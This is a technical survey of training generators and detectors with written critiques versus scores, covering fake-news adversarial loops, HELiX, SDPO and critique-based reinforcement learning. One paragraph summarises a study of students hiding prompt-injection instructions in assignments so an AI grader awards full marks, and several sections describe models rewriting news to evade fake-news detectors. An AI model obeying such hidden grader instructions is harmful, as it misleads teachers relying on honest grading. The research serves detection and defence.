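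Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total for each attempt. They proved that the gap in how much data the two need is at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data cover the steps a good policy would take. The second learner can estimate the rewards of individual steps by fitting them to the totals.

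In the puzzle, the difficulty lies in meeting that assumption. A learner that guesses at random completes the right sequence once in 100,000 attempts, so its data barely cover that sequence. A learner that already picks the right option half the time completes it once in 32. The exponential gap therefore matters most when the learner knows little, but current language models usually start with considerable relevant knowledge.

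A detector's probability can work as a graded score or as little more than a pass or fail. The generator can find its faults one by one if the probability rises each time it repairs a suspicious claim, but not if the probability stays near zero until every fault is gone. The overconfident detector in *MAGA-Bench* was close to the second case.

Language models benefit from written feedback on their errors, though the gains are much smaller than in the puzzle. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had a large model plant errors in them, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. The same model and a small one then each tried to improve the 2,000 damaged answers.

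Without feedback, the large model repaired 86.3% of the errors and the small one 42.7%. With feedback on the error, they repaired 95.6% and 77.9%, gains of 9 and 35 percentage points. The setup favoured feedback, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it. The judge also checked every revision against written advice on how to fix the error, so a model that received that advice had in effect seen the grading criteria.

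### HELiX

To show that a learner can exploit informative feedback, Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX. After each piece of feedback, it takes these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis whose average verifier loss exceeds the lowest average by more than a set margin.
2. If one action is best under all the hypotheses that remain, take it.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts.

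The last step is deliberately optimistic. The action earns a high reward if the hopeful hypothesis is right, and otherwise the feedback tends to provide evidence against that hypothesis.

The theory judges a learner by its regret, the total reward that it loses over $T$ rounds by not taking the best action every time. For HELiX, regret grows no faster than

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\sqrt{d}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. The average loss per attempt shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many attempts. If the verifier's loss is a squared error, the bound improves to the $\sqrt{T}$ that is usual for learning from rewards, and halving takes four times as many.

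This is a weak guarantee for small problems. A learner can lose at most one unit of reward per round, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds about $d^2$, even ignoring the other factors. For the version of the puzzle where feedback gives the position of the first error, that is 2,500 attempts, while simple elimination needs at most 46. The bound is useful because it covers any problem that meets its assumptions.

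Xu and colleagues also built a practical version using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model proposes three hypotheses with an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all three, the program takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score.

The tests of HELiX used two games, each limited to 20 turns. In Battleship, the model fires at a hidden grid and learns whether it hit one of three ships. In Minesweeper, it uncovers squares and sees how many mines lie next to each. HELiX collected more reward in both games than a baseline that proposed one hypothesis and one action per turn. It also beat a version without the consensus step. A variant that scored each action relative to random alternatives, much as GRPO compares a draft with its group, did better still.

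HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. More importantly, every version received the same feedback, so the games don't compare feedback in words with scores. They show that a model can make better use of feedback in words by testing several hypotheses. The model's weights also didn't change, so the experiments don't show whether critiques would reduce the number of rollouts needed in training.

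### What the theory assumes

The guarantee requires a known reward mapping, a usable verifier and unbiased feedback. The true hypothesis must also be among those the learner considers. Adversarial training makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

With a known reward mapping, the learner can work out what each action would earn if a given hypothesis were true. HELiX uses a language model to estimate this. An error of up to $\delta$ in the estimates adds only about $2\delta$ to the regret per attempt, but for a detector the errors may not be small. "It distrusts unnamed sources" is a reasonable hypothesis about the ferry story, but it doesn't determine the score of any particular draft. If the detector relies on text length or some other quirk, the language model may never propose the true hypothesis.

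A verifier is usable only if the learner can tell which hypotheses a critique contradicts. This is easy if the critique names the inspector, but a remark that the story "feels off" contradicts almost none of them. Xu and colleagues calculate that an average verifier error of $\Delta$ adds regret on the order of $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per attempt. An error of 0.01 could therefore add about 0.1 to the regret per attempt, a tenth of the full range of rewards.

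Unbiased feedback doesn't have to be right every time. Formally, let $O$ be the feedback that an action $a$ gets if a hypothesis $\eta$ is true. Then for every other hypothesis $\eta'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a,O,\eta)]\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(a,O,\eta')]$$

In words, if $\eta$ is true, no other hypothesis fits the feedback better on average. Xu and colleagues checked one consequence of this by hand in ten games of Battleship and found the true hypothesis still among the language model's candidates at about 96% of the steps. This result is encouraging, but the test was undemanding because the game program always reports hits and misses correctly. It mainly measured the model's ability to propose sensible hypotheses.

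Random text satisfies this condition but gives the learner no information about which hypothesis is true, because it is equally likely under all of them. If an action's reward is uncertain, it stays uncertain no matter how often the learner tries the action, so the transfer eluder dimension is infinite. No algorithm can learn from this feedback.

Learning can still be possible when the dimension is infinite. If the feedback names the best action but not the other actions' rewards, the dimension can be infinite, yet the learner can succeed on its next attempt. Xu and colleagues therefore stress that their measure is not a lower bound on difficulty. HELiX handles this case through its consensus step, since all remaining hypotheses have the same best action.

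An opponent's critique can do more damage than random text. Suppose the detector reacts to the unnamed inspector in the ferry story. An unreliable but honest critic blames the inspector in 40% of its notes and spreads the other 60% evenly over six harmless details. If the verifier gives a hypothesis a loss of 1 whenever a note blames a different detail, the true hypothesis averages 0.6 and each false one 0.9. With enough notes, the learner identifies the true hypothesis.

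Now suppose an opponent writes the notes and directs the whole 60% at the word "Tuesday". The true hypothesis still averages 0.6, but the Tuesday hypothesis averages 0.4, so the learner eventually discards the true hypothesis. This critic is right exactly as often as the honest one, and further notes only strengthen the mistake. If a detector writes its own critiques and is rewarded for catching fakes, training could push it to do this.

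A cautious generator could also include hypotheses about the critic, such as "it always blames something harmless". This could work against an opponent that gives consistently misleading feedback, but an opponent can change how it misleads. The theory assumes that a fixed rule produces the feedback. Xu and colleagues outline a version in which an adversary could choose the feedback freely, but leave its guarantees to future work.

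Even an honest critic poses a problem if the detector retrains between rounds, because the true hypothesis then changes. HELiX never restores a hypothesis it has discarded, so it could rule out an explanation that was false of the old detector but is true of the new one.

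## Detectors that explain their verdicts to the generator

Although adversarial training fits the theory's assumptions poorly, several research groups have built loops in which the detector returns written critiques to the generator, mostly to study fake news.

### A fact-check as feedback

Language models are good at spotting false claims from fact-checking websites, partly because they saw many of those claims in training. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, wanted a harder test. They took 431 NBC News stories from the first half of March 2024, too recent to be in the training data of the models they tested, and had GPT-4o write false versions. After an initial rewrite, the program ran six rounds of these steps:

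1. GPT-4o writes eight new false versions of the story.
2. A filter, also GPT-4o, votes ten times on whether each version contradicts the real story. A version needs at least nine votes to survive, and it must keep most of the original wording.
3. The detector, again GPT-4o, rates how plausible each surviving version is on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest-rated version goes forward.
4. The detector compares that version with related articles from a collection of 811,000 and lists three suspicious points.
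5. The generator gets the list along with its last version and tries again.

No model's weights change at any point, and the feedback on a story affects only that story.

One of the real stories reported low turnout in an Iranian parliamentary election. The generator's first attempt moved the election to Saudi Arabia. The detector rated this version 2.06, and its critique was that Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the fifth round, the generator had moved the election back to Iran and falsified other details instead, and the rating was 9.17.

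Between the first round and the sixth, the detector's ROC-AUC fell from 82.4% to 64.9%. The fakes also lowered the scores of models that had no part in writing them. Llama 3.1, for example, fell from 81.3% to 67.4% when using the same article collection. Better evidence prevented much of the decline, and GPT-4o with Google results fell only from 93.1% to 86.1%. The researchers checked 100 of the final stories themselves, with Google but without labels, and got 99% right. The false claims were therefore still easy to refute, and the generator had mainly adapted to what this detector missed when it relied on these articles.

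Chen and colleagues also ran versions of the loop with less feedback. When the detector gave no explanation, its score still determined which of the eight drafts was best, but the generator received no information about what was wrong with that draft. A lower ROC-AUC means the fakes are more convincing.

| Feedback in the loop | ROC-AUC after round one (%) | ROC-AUC after round two (%) |
|---|---|---|
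| Explanation and score, using retrieved articles | 82.4 | 76.9 |
| Explanation written without retrieved articles | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| Score only, using retrieved articles | 86.1 | 82.0 |
| Score only, without retrieved articles | 84.9 | 81.1 |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing critiques against scores. After two rounds, the loop with full feedback was 5.1 points ahead of the same loop with the score alone. With about 400 stories of each kind, a ROC-AUC near 80% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain the lead of 0.7 to 1.6 points that explanations without retrieved articles had over the two score-only versions.

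The explanations therefore seem to have helped mainly by passing on facts from the retrieved articles. The generator could not look those articles up, and a score can't convey what is in them. The difference grew over time. After six rounds, explanations based on retrieved articles had brought the detector down to 64.9%, compared with 71.4% for explanations without them.

The score-only loops also lowered ROC-AUC, by about four points between the first and second rounds, compared with 5.5 for the full feedback, even though choosing one draft from eight conveys at most three bits of information. The researchers ran these loops for only two rounds to save resources, so it isn't known whether they would have stalled or caught up. They also used the score only to select drafts, whereas reinforcement learning would use a scalar reward to update the generator's weights.

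### Turning a classifier's verdict into words

GPT-4o can describe what looks suspicious, but many detectors are small classifiers that output only a probability. RADAR, the five-round system of Ma and colleagues, uses one of these, DeBERTa-v3-base, which takes little compute to run and retrain. (An unrelated 2023 detector of machine-written text is also called RADAR.) The researchers also wanted to avoid policy gradients, which had made text GANs unstable, so they needed a way to get a critique from a model that can't generate text.

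They begin with integrated gradients, a method that divides a classifier's output among the words of its input. The classifier represents a text as a long list of numbers $x$. The method compares $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$ and gives the number $x_i$ the share

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output. In other words, it moves gradually from the baseline to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each number on the way. The shares sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs. The program adds up the shares that belong to each word, drops common words and keeps the five highest-scoring words as "suspicious tokens".

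These words show what the detector reacted to but not why. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the top word was "disclosure", with a score of 2.17, followed by "inquired" with 1.48. A generator could do little with words and scores alone. A language model therefore reads the five words and their scores, the detector's probability, the fake article, and the real article it was based on. It then writes the other two parts of the verbal adversarial feedback, which are the reasons for detection and suggestions for the next draft.

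The critic is the generator's own base model with its fine-tuning switched off, and it has to guess why the detector gave its verdict from a few numbers.

Two thresholds on the detector's probability control what happens to each fake:

- If the detector puts the probability that the story is real at 0.5 or less, the generator gets the full critique in the next round.
- Above 0.5, the generator gets only the score.
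- Above 0.6, the fake also counts as a success. The program can show it to the generator later as an example, and it may use it for fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning minimizes

$$L_G = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.01\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term makes the successful fake more likely, and the second keeps the policy $\pi_\theta$ close to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The published algorithm takes one such step per round, on a single fake drawn from the best ones. Five steps can hardly change a model with about four billion parameters, so nearly all of the generator's adaptation must come from the critiques and examples in its prompt.

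The critiques are also slightly out of date, because the detector trains on each batch of fakes before the generator reads the critiques of that batch. The first critiques describe a detector that has not yet trained on any of the generator's fakes.

RADAR's detector learns only from labels, so critiques can help it only by changing the fakes it trains on. Ma and colleagues tested this indirect effect by running the system with and without verbal feedback on three small generators. They measured the detector's ROC-AUC (higher is better) on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had released, so the test fakes came from a different generator.

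| Generator | Detector's ROC-AUC with critiques (%) | Without critiques (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.18 | 71.22 | 2.96 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 75.13 | 73.55 | 1.58 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 75.58 | 72.61 | 2.97 |

The critiques helped with all three generators. The evidence is weak, because the researchers didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, and three gains out of three would happen one time in eight even if critiques did nothing.

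Other settings mattered more. RADAR's detector reads three related articles along with each story. ROC-AUC was 7 to 10 points lower when the detector read only one, and 3 to 6 points lower when it read five. It is odd that two extra articles lowered it so much. The system seems sensitive to small changes, which is a reason for caution about a gain of two or three points from any one of them.

An earlier version of the paper reported a much higher ROC-AUC of 86.98% for the full system, but a similar drop of 1.73 points without the critiques. Removing the examples of successful fakes lowered the score by 1.75 points, and removing both lowered it by 2.78. The examples, which the program had picked by score, therefore helped about as much as the critiques, and their benefits partly overlapped.

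Ma and colleagues also tested RADAR on new fakes written by GPT-5.3 Instant, a commercial model that played no part in training. RADAR held up better on these than the systems they compared it with, which is good evidence that the detector had learned more than patterns specific to one small generator. But the result is due to the whole system, and above all to retrieval on the detector's side, which brought the largest gains in the main experiments.

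### Learning through prompts on both sides

RADAR's generator adapts almost entirely through its prompt, so a natural next step is to stop updating weights altogether. Prompt optimization improves a model's written instructions while keeping its weights fixed. The critique that guides the revision is often called a textual gradient, by analogy with the numerical gradient used to update weights. Researchers disagree about how far that analogy holds.

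*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) applied this idea to both the generator and the detector. The system, SALF, starts with false stories from a Chinese dataset of social media posts and an English dataset of celebrity gossip. The generator, DeepSeek V3, rewrites a story to make it more credible while keeping its meaning.

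The detector is a debate between copies of GPT-4o mini. One team defends the story and another attacks it, in opening statements, questioning and rebuttal, and closing statements. A judge model then uses the transcript to classify the story as true or fake.

The transcript $R$ is the raw material for the critique. If $f$ is the fake and $\theta_G$ the generator's prompt, an update takes three calls to a language model:

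$$\mathcal{L}=\text{evaluate}(f,R),\qquad \nabla=\text{analyze}(\theta_G,\mathcal{L}),\qquad \theta_G'=\text{optimize}(\theta_G,\nabla)$$

The "loss" $\mathcal{L}$ is a paragraph on the weaknesses the debate exposed. The "gradient" $\nabla$ is a list of proposed changes to the prompt, and the last call rewrites the prompt to make them. These steps follow the order of ordinary training but don't use its mathematics, so a proposed change of wording may not help.

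Tian and colleagues tested the rewritten stories on five detectors. They measured F1 on fake stories, which combines the share of fakes that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Averaged over the detectors, F1 fell by 53.4% on the Chinese dataset and 34.2% on the English one, relative to its starting level. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, the two models that ran the loop, lost 65% to 85% as detectors. The other three lost between 4% and 52%.

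Human readers also did worse on the new versions, with their F1 on fakes falling from 0.708 to 0.507 in Chinese and from 0.615 to 0.214 in English.

It's unclear how much of this is due to critiques. In the published algorithm, the generator writes its first new version before the first debate, and the figures for the five detectors are for that version. If the experiments followed the algorithm, those falls came from a capable model polishing a clumsy story before it had received any critique. The second version could draw on the debate. It lowered the F1 of ARG, the strongest detector on the original stories, from 0.552 to 0.516 in Chinese and from 0.565 to 0.504 in English, but the study didn't compare it with a second rewrite that used no feedback.

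SALF's detector changes only after it misses a fake. The program then adds the strategy from the generator's prompt to the instructions of the team that attacks the story. This gives the detector far more information than a critique would, and a real defender would rarely have it. With it, the detector's F1 on fakes rose by 7.3 points in Chinese, to 0.356, and by 7.7 points in English, to 0.696.

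This test contained only fakes. With no real stories to flag by mistake, every flag is correct, and F1 depends only on the share of fakes caught, $r$:

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

In the published figures, the share of fakes caught rose from 16.5% to 21.7% after the update for the Chinese detector, and from 44.9% to 53.4% for the English one. A detector that had only become more likely to label any article fake would show the same improvement, so we can't conclude from this test that either detector became better at telling fakes from real news.

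The earlier *LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 as both generator and detector, and passes explanations in both directions. When the detector catches a fake story, it explains its verdict to the generator, and when it misses one, the generator explains to the detector how it falsified the story. In a further stage, a third copy of the model explains the detector's mistakes on labelled news.

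This detector, unlike RADAR's, learns from critiques, and its tests included real news. Its F1, averaged over real and fake stories, was 0.804 on the Chinese dataset and 0.823 on the English one, compared with 0.725 and 0.702 for GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting. Without the review stage, the scores were 0.760 and 0.765, so the exchange with the generator accounts for about half of these gains. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the generator improved.

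The approach also works outside fake news. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt injection attacks in which students hide instructions in an assignment so that an AI grader will give it full marks. Over eight rounds, language models wrote critiques of the attack and defence prompts and revised the prompts in turn. On real student submissions, the share of attacks that the defence caught rose from 8% to 84%, while the share of honest submissions that it cleared fell from 99% to 89%. The best defence from outside the study, a handwritten prompt, caught 64% of attacks and cleared 91% of honest submissions.

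### What the scores still decide

All five systems use critiques to propose changes, but they also use numbers or pass-or-fail verdicts to control the loop.

| Study | Who writes the generator's critique | How the detector learns | What a number or verdict decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The detector | It doesn't | Which of eight drafts goes forward |
| Ma and colleagues | The generator's base model | From labels | Who gets a critique, and which fakes count as successes |
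| Tian and colleagues | A model that reads the debate | By reading the generator's strategy after a miss | When the detector changes and when the loop stops |
| Wang and colleagues | The detector | From the generator's explanations and reviews of its own mistakes | Which side learns |
| Liu and colleagues | A model that reads the failed attempts | From critiques of its prompt | Which prompts survive |

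The reliance on numbers is clearest in the prompt-based systems. In the grading study, a model can propose any number of new defence prompts, but only the highest-scoring ones stay in the pool. The score is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of honest work cleared. A critique therefore has a lasting effect only if its prompt scores well, which limits the harm from bad critiques because their prompts will probably score badly and drop out.

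SALF has no numerical loss that could level off, so Tian and colleagues define a reward to tell the program when to stop. For the generator it is

$$\text{Reward}_G = 0.5\times\text{evasion}+0.5\times\text{similarity}$$

where evasion is the share of fakes that the debate fails to catch, and similarity measures how well the new version keeps the meaning of the original story. On the English dataset, the second round raised evasion from 55.1% to 59.4%, but similarity slipped from 0.896 to 0.885. The reward rose from 0.724 to 0.739. This gain is smaller than the chosen threshold of 0.05, so by this rule the generator was close to its limit after two rounds. With a threshold of 0.01, the same critiques would have looked worth continuing.

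A direct comparison of the two signals would keep the generator, the detector and the number of drafts the same. One copy of the generator would train on the detector's score, for instance with GRPO, and another would learn from critiques. None of the five groups ran this experiment. Ma and colleagues present verbal feedback as a replacement for scalar rewards, but no generator in their main experiments or appendices trains on the score alone. Their critiques also come with the detector's probability, so the generator gets both signals.

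RADAR's results therefore show that critiques add a little to a loop that already selects its successes by score. They don't show that critiques would beat proper reinforcement learning, since the system's score-based learning amounts to a few examples and five small weight updates. Chen and colleagues come closer to that comparison with their score-only loops. Their result favours critiques, but only for a fixed generator, over two rounds, and with a critic that could look up facts.

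### Whose reasons the generator reads

An explanation is useful to the generator if it describes what will change the detector's verdict. This is hard to ensure even when the detector writes the explanation itself. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the rating and the list of suspicious points come from separate calls to GPT-4o, and the detector has to list three points whatever rating it gives the story. The rating and the list can therefore differ widely. For the fifth version of the Iranian election story, the detector correctly noted that the election was on the wrong day and that other reports gave a different cause for earlier protests, but the rating of 9.17 hardly reflected these errors.

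A generator given only this explanation would treat its fake as a failure and repair details that the detector hadn't penalized. The score shows that the fake succeeded, while the explanation identifies errors that a better detector might penalize. Having the generator fix those errors might even help train robust detectors, though none of these studies tested that.

RADAR's design creates a gap between the critic's reasons and the detector's verdict, because only the critic receives the real article. The detector gets just the story and a few related articles, and the researchers removed the original articles from the collection it searches. Suppose the ferry story mentions an inspector and the real report doesn't. The critic may give the inspector as the reason for detection, although the detector couldn't make that comparison and may have reacted to an awkward verb.

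The suspicious words are meant to prevent this by tying the critique to the detector's actual response, but they do so only loosely. In the example where "disclosure" had the highest score, the critique cited two other phrases as problems, one of them an ordinary job title, and didn't mention "disclosure". Ma and colleagues don't report how often the stated reasons match what affected the detector's output. One could test this by changing only what the critique cites and checking whether the probability rises.

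None of these critics has a reason to deceive, since no one rewards them for keeping the generator weak.

### When a critique makes a fake true

Critiques can also corrupt the labels that the detector trains on. One of the two remedies in the critique of the ferry story was to leave the cause of the cancellations open. A generator that follows this advice will write that the company cancelled Tuesday's sailings and has given no reason, which is what the genuine report said. The story is now true, but the training program still labels it fake because it came from the generator.

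RADAR faces this risk because its critic can compare the fake with the real article. The false claim is the easiest fault to find, and the most obvious advice is to correct it. As a partial safeguard, every rewrite must also make a factual change of a randomly chosen type, but Ma and colleagues describe no check that the finished story still contradicts the original.

A few true stories mislabeled "fake" can have a large effect. If the detector gives one of them a 0.95 probability of being real, the story adds about 3.0 to the loss, about as much as 23 correctly labeled fakes that the detector gives a 0.12 probability. The update then pushes the detector to give accurate reporting lower scores.

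The selection of successes makes the problem worse, because true stories are more likely to pass. Suppose that 7% of the supposed fakes are accidentally true, and that the detector passes 60% of true stories and 20% of false ones. True stories would then make up

$$\frac{0.07\times0.6}{0.07\times0.6+0.93\times0.2}\approx 18\%$$

of the successes. The generator would see these as examples to imitate, and they would teach it that the best way to pass as genuine is to stop changing the facts.

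Chen and colleagues use a filter to remove such stories before the detector ranks them, but it misses some. When they read the final stories by hand, they found that 29 of 431 no longer contradicted the original, and they removed these from the dataset. The share of such stories was about 7% in both the first and last rounds, so the critiques didn't increase it while the filter was in place.

The same figures can be used to check how far label errors distort the results. If a share $\epsilon$ of the fakes is really true and gets the same ratings as real news, a detector whose correct ROC-AUC is $A$ will appear to have

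$$(1-\epsilon)A+\frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

If 7% of the items labeled fake were actually true, a score of 82.4% would fall to about 80.1%. It would fall to 64.9% only if more than half of them were true, so label errors can't explain the main result of Chen and colleagues. But an error of two or three points is about as large as the benefit RADAR got from its critiques.

SALF largely avoids the problem by starting from false stories and telling the generator to preserve their meaning. Human evaluators judged that 98% of the rewrites did so. But the generator mostly improves the style of existing falsehoods, so the detector trains less on new ones.

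## Turning critiques into weight updates while a score judges the result

The fake-news systems mostly put critiques into a prompt and hardly changed the generator's weights. Other researchers train the weights on critiques, and many of them also keep a score or a test. They reason that critiques can show a model how to improve, and they use the score to check that the new version is better. If the generator follows a bad critique of the ferry story, the detector will probably catch the revised draft, and the low score will keep training from reinforcing it.

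### Better revisions, same first drafts

The obvious way to combine critiques with scores is to let the model write an attempt, show it a critique, let it revise, and apply GRPO to the scores of both attempts. Song and colleagues, in their February 2026 work on text feedback, found that this mostly teaches a model to use critiques. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on critiques written by the much larger Qwen3-235B. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, the trained model solved 35.2% at the first attempt, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on single attempts without critiques. On a shortest-path puzzle, the figures were 38.4% and 38.5%.

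The quantity that this training maximizes shows why:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(y_0)+R(y_1)\right],\qquad y_0\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\quad y_1\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_0,c)$$

The critique $c$ appears only in the prompt for the second attempt $y_1$. Training on a successful revision makes the generator more likely to revise well when it sees a critique, but doesn't directly make it more likely to write that text from the prompt $x$ alone. The generator could become very good at removing unnamed inspectors on request and still invent them in every first draft.

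Both tasks use the same weights, so some of the skill can carry over. It did on another puzzle, Binary Matrix, where first-attempt accuracy reached 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for training on single attempts. But a developer can't count on the skill carrying over, and an adversarial generator is only useful without a critic if its first drafts improve.

### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

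Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, trains the first attempt directly. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes an attempt $y$ in response to a prompt $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as the error message from a program that crashed. If another attempt in the same group succeeded, the training program adds it as a sample solution.
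3. The same model reads the prompt and the feedback, and recalculates the probability of each word in the original attempt. It doesn't write anything new.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

The model that sees the feedback is called the self-teacher, and the model that doesn't is the student. The loss adds up the distance between them at every position $t$:

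$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})]\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. The symbol sg means the program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making those probabilities stop depending on the feedback.

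The gradient of this loss has the same form as a policy gradient, with a separate advantage for every possible next word $v$:

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the generator has written that the company cancelled the sailings "after an" and gives "inspector" a probability of 0.30 as the next word. When a critique saying the inspector looks suspicious is added to its context, the probability drops to 0.03. The advantage is $\log(0.03/0.30)$, or about −2.3. If "official" rises from 0.10 to 0.40, its advantage is about +1.4. The word "Tuesday's" might fall from 0.90 to 0.88, an advantage of only −0.02. GRPO would give every word of this failed draft the same advantage, −0.25.

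The update also weights each advantage by the student's own probability for the word. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.40 has an advantage of 8.3, but the update barely raises its probability because the student's starting probability is so low. SDPO therefore works best when the student already gives the correction a reasonable probability.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the same 131 problems were used for training and evaluation. The evaluation added tests of each program but no new problems.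 The comparison is fair because the same was true for GRPO, but it mainly measures how fast each method learns a small set of problems.

The written feedback accounts for only part of the gain. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages, 42.6% with only sample solutions from the model's own successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Since the tests determine which attempts succeed, SDPO still depends heavily on a pass-or-fail verdict, even though no reward appears in its loss. SDPO also beat GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6% on science questions and tool use, where there was no written feedback and the teacher saw only successful attempts. Some of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from giving each word its own credit, which doesn't require written feedback.

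The method also needs a model that can interpret the feedback. Within the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest models and grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods, with GRPO supplying 90% of the advantage term, helped the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

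The teacher must not change too quickly either. When it changed in step with the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Teachers that changed more slowly reached about 50%.

### Imitating one's own refinement

SDPO never finds out whether the model would have written a better answer after reading the feedback. The first of two methods by Song and colleagues does. The model writes a first attempt $y_0$, reads a critique and writes a revision $y_1$, which gets a score. The update then changes the probability of the revision given the original prompt alone:

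$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\big(R(y_1)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x),\qquad b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(y_0^{(j)})$$

The baseline $b$ is the average score of the $N$ first attempts. GRPO would normally use the average score of the revisions, but this fails when the critiques work well. Suppose one of four ferry drafts gets past the detector at first, and all four do after revision. The revisions average 1, so each would have an advantage of 0 and the generator would learn nothing from them. Compared with the first attempts, which average 0.25, each revision has an advantage of 0.75. If revisions succeed 95% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight consist entirely of successes, and GRPO's usual baseline would give every revision in those groups an advantage of 0.

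There is a price for training on text that the model wrote with help. To keep the policy gradient unbiased, each update should be multiplied by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)}$$

This corrects for the model being less likely to write $y_1$ without the critique. But the ratio is a product over all the words. If each of 200 words is 5% less likely without the critique, the product is about 0.00004, so a few unusual revisions can dominate training. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the correction out and accepting some bias.

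Their results table below shows first-attempt performance without any critique. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and a model judge scored writing out of ten.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Imitating refinements | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
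| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and modest on mathematics. This may be partly because the critic was about 30 times as large as the learner, so its critiques could contain strategies that no score could convey. When the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the refinement method did worse. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but the experiment doesn't show how well a critic no stronger than the learner would work.

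The two writing tests most resemble an adversarial generator's job. The trained models' lead over GRPO shrank on WritingBench, which includes kinds of writing other than the stories they were trained on. A competing method that used feedback to improve text without changing weights scored 8.25 on the stories, well above GRPO, but did no better than the untrained model on Knights and Knaves. A generator that writes short articles might therefore get much of the benefit of critiques without training.

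*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) combines critiques with scores to train a product recommender, much as *Critique-GRPO* does for reasoning problems. A language model plays the customer and writes a review of each recommended item, and the recommender then tries again. GRPO scores the original and revised recommendations together, mainly by whether they match the item that the real customer chose next. The simulated reviews affect only which items the recommender tries, and the real customer's choice determines what it learns. In tests on three sets of Amazon reviews, this method made the recommendations more accurate.

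### Learning to predict the feedback

The second method by Song and colleagues makes the critique itself something to learn. The model practises writing the critique $c$ that its attempt $y$ received, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts. Training maximizes

$$J-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. The generator would learn to look at its own ferry story and predict that the critic will object to the inspector. Every failed draft then provides a lesson, even when successes are rare.

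Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques can also make a model better at producing answers, because both tasks draw on the same internal representations. Predicting critiques, they argue, develops features that rare rewards would leave untrained. They prove a version of this claim for a simplified model that learns from a fixed batch of attempts. In the experiments, predicting critiques worked best on the puzzles and mathematics, while imitating refinements worked best on writing.

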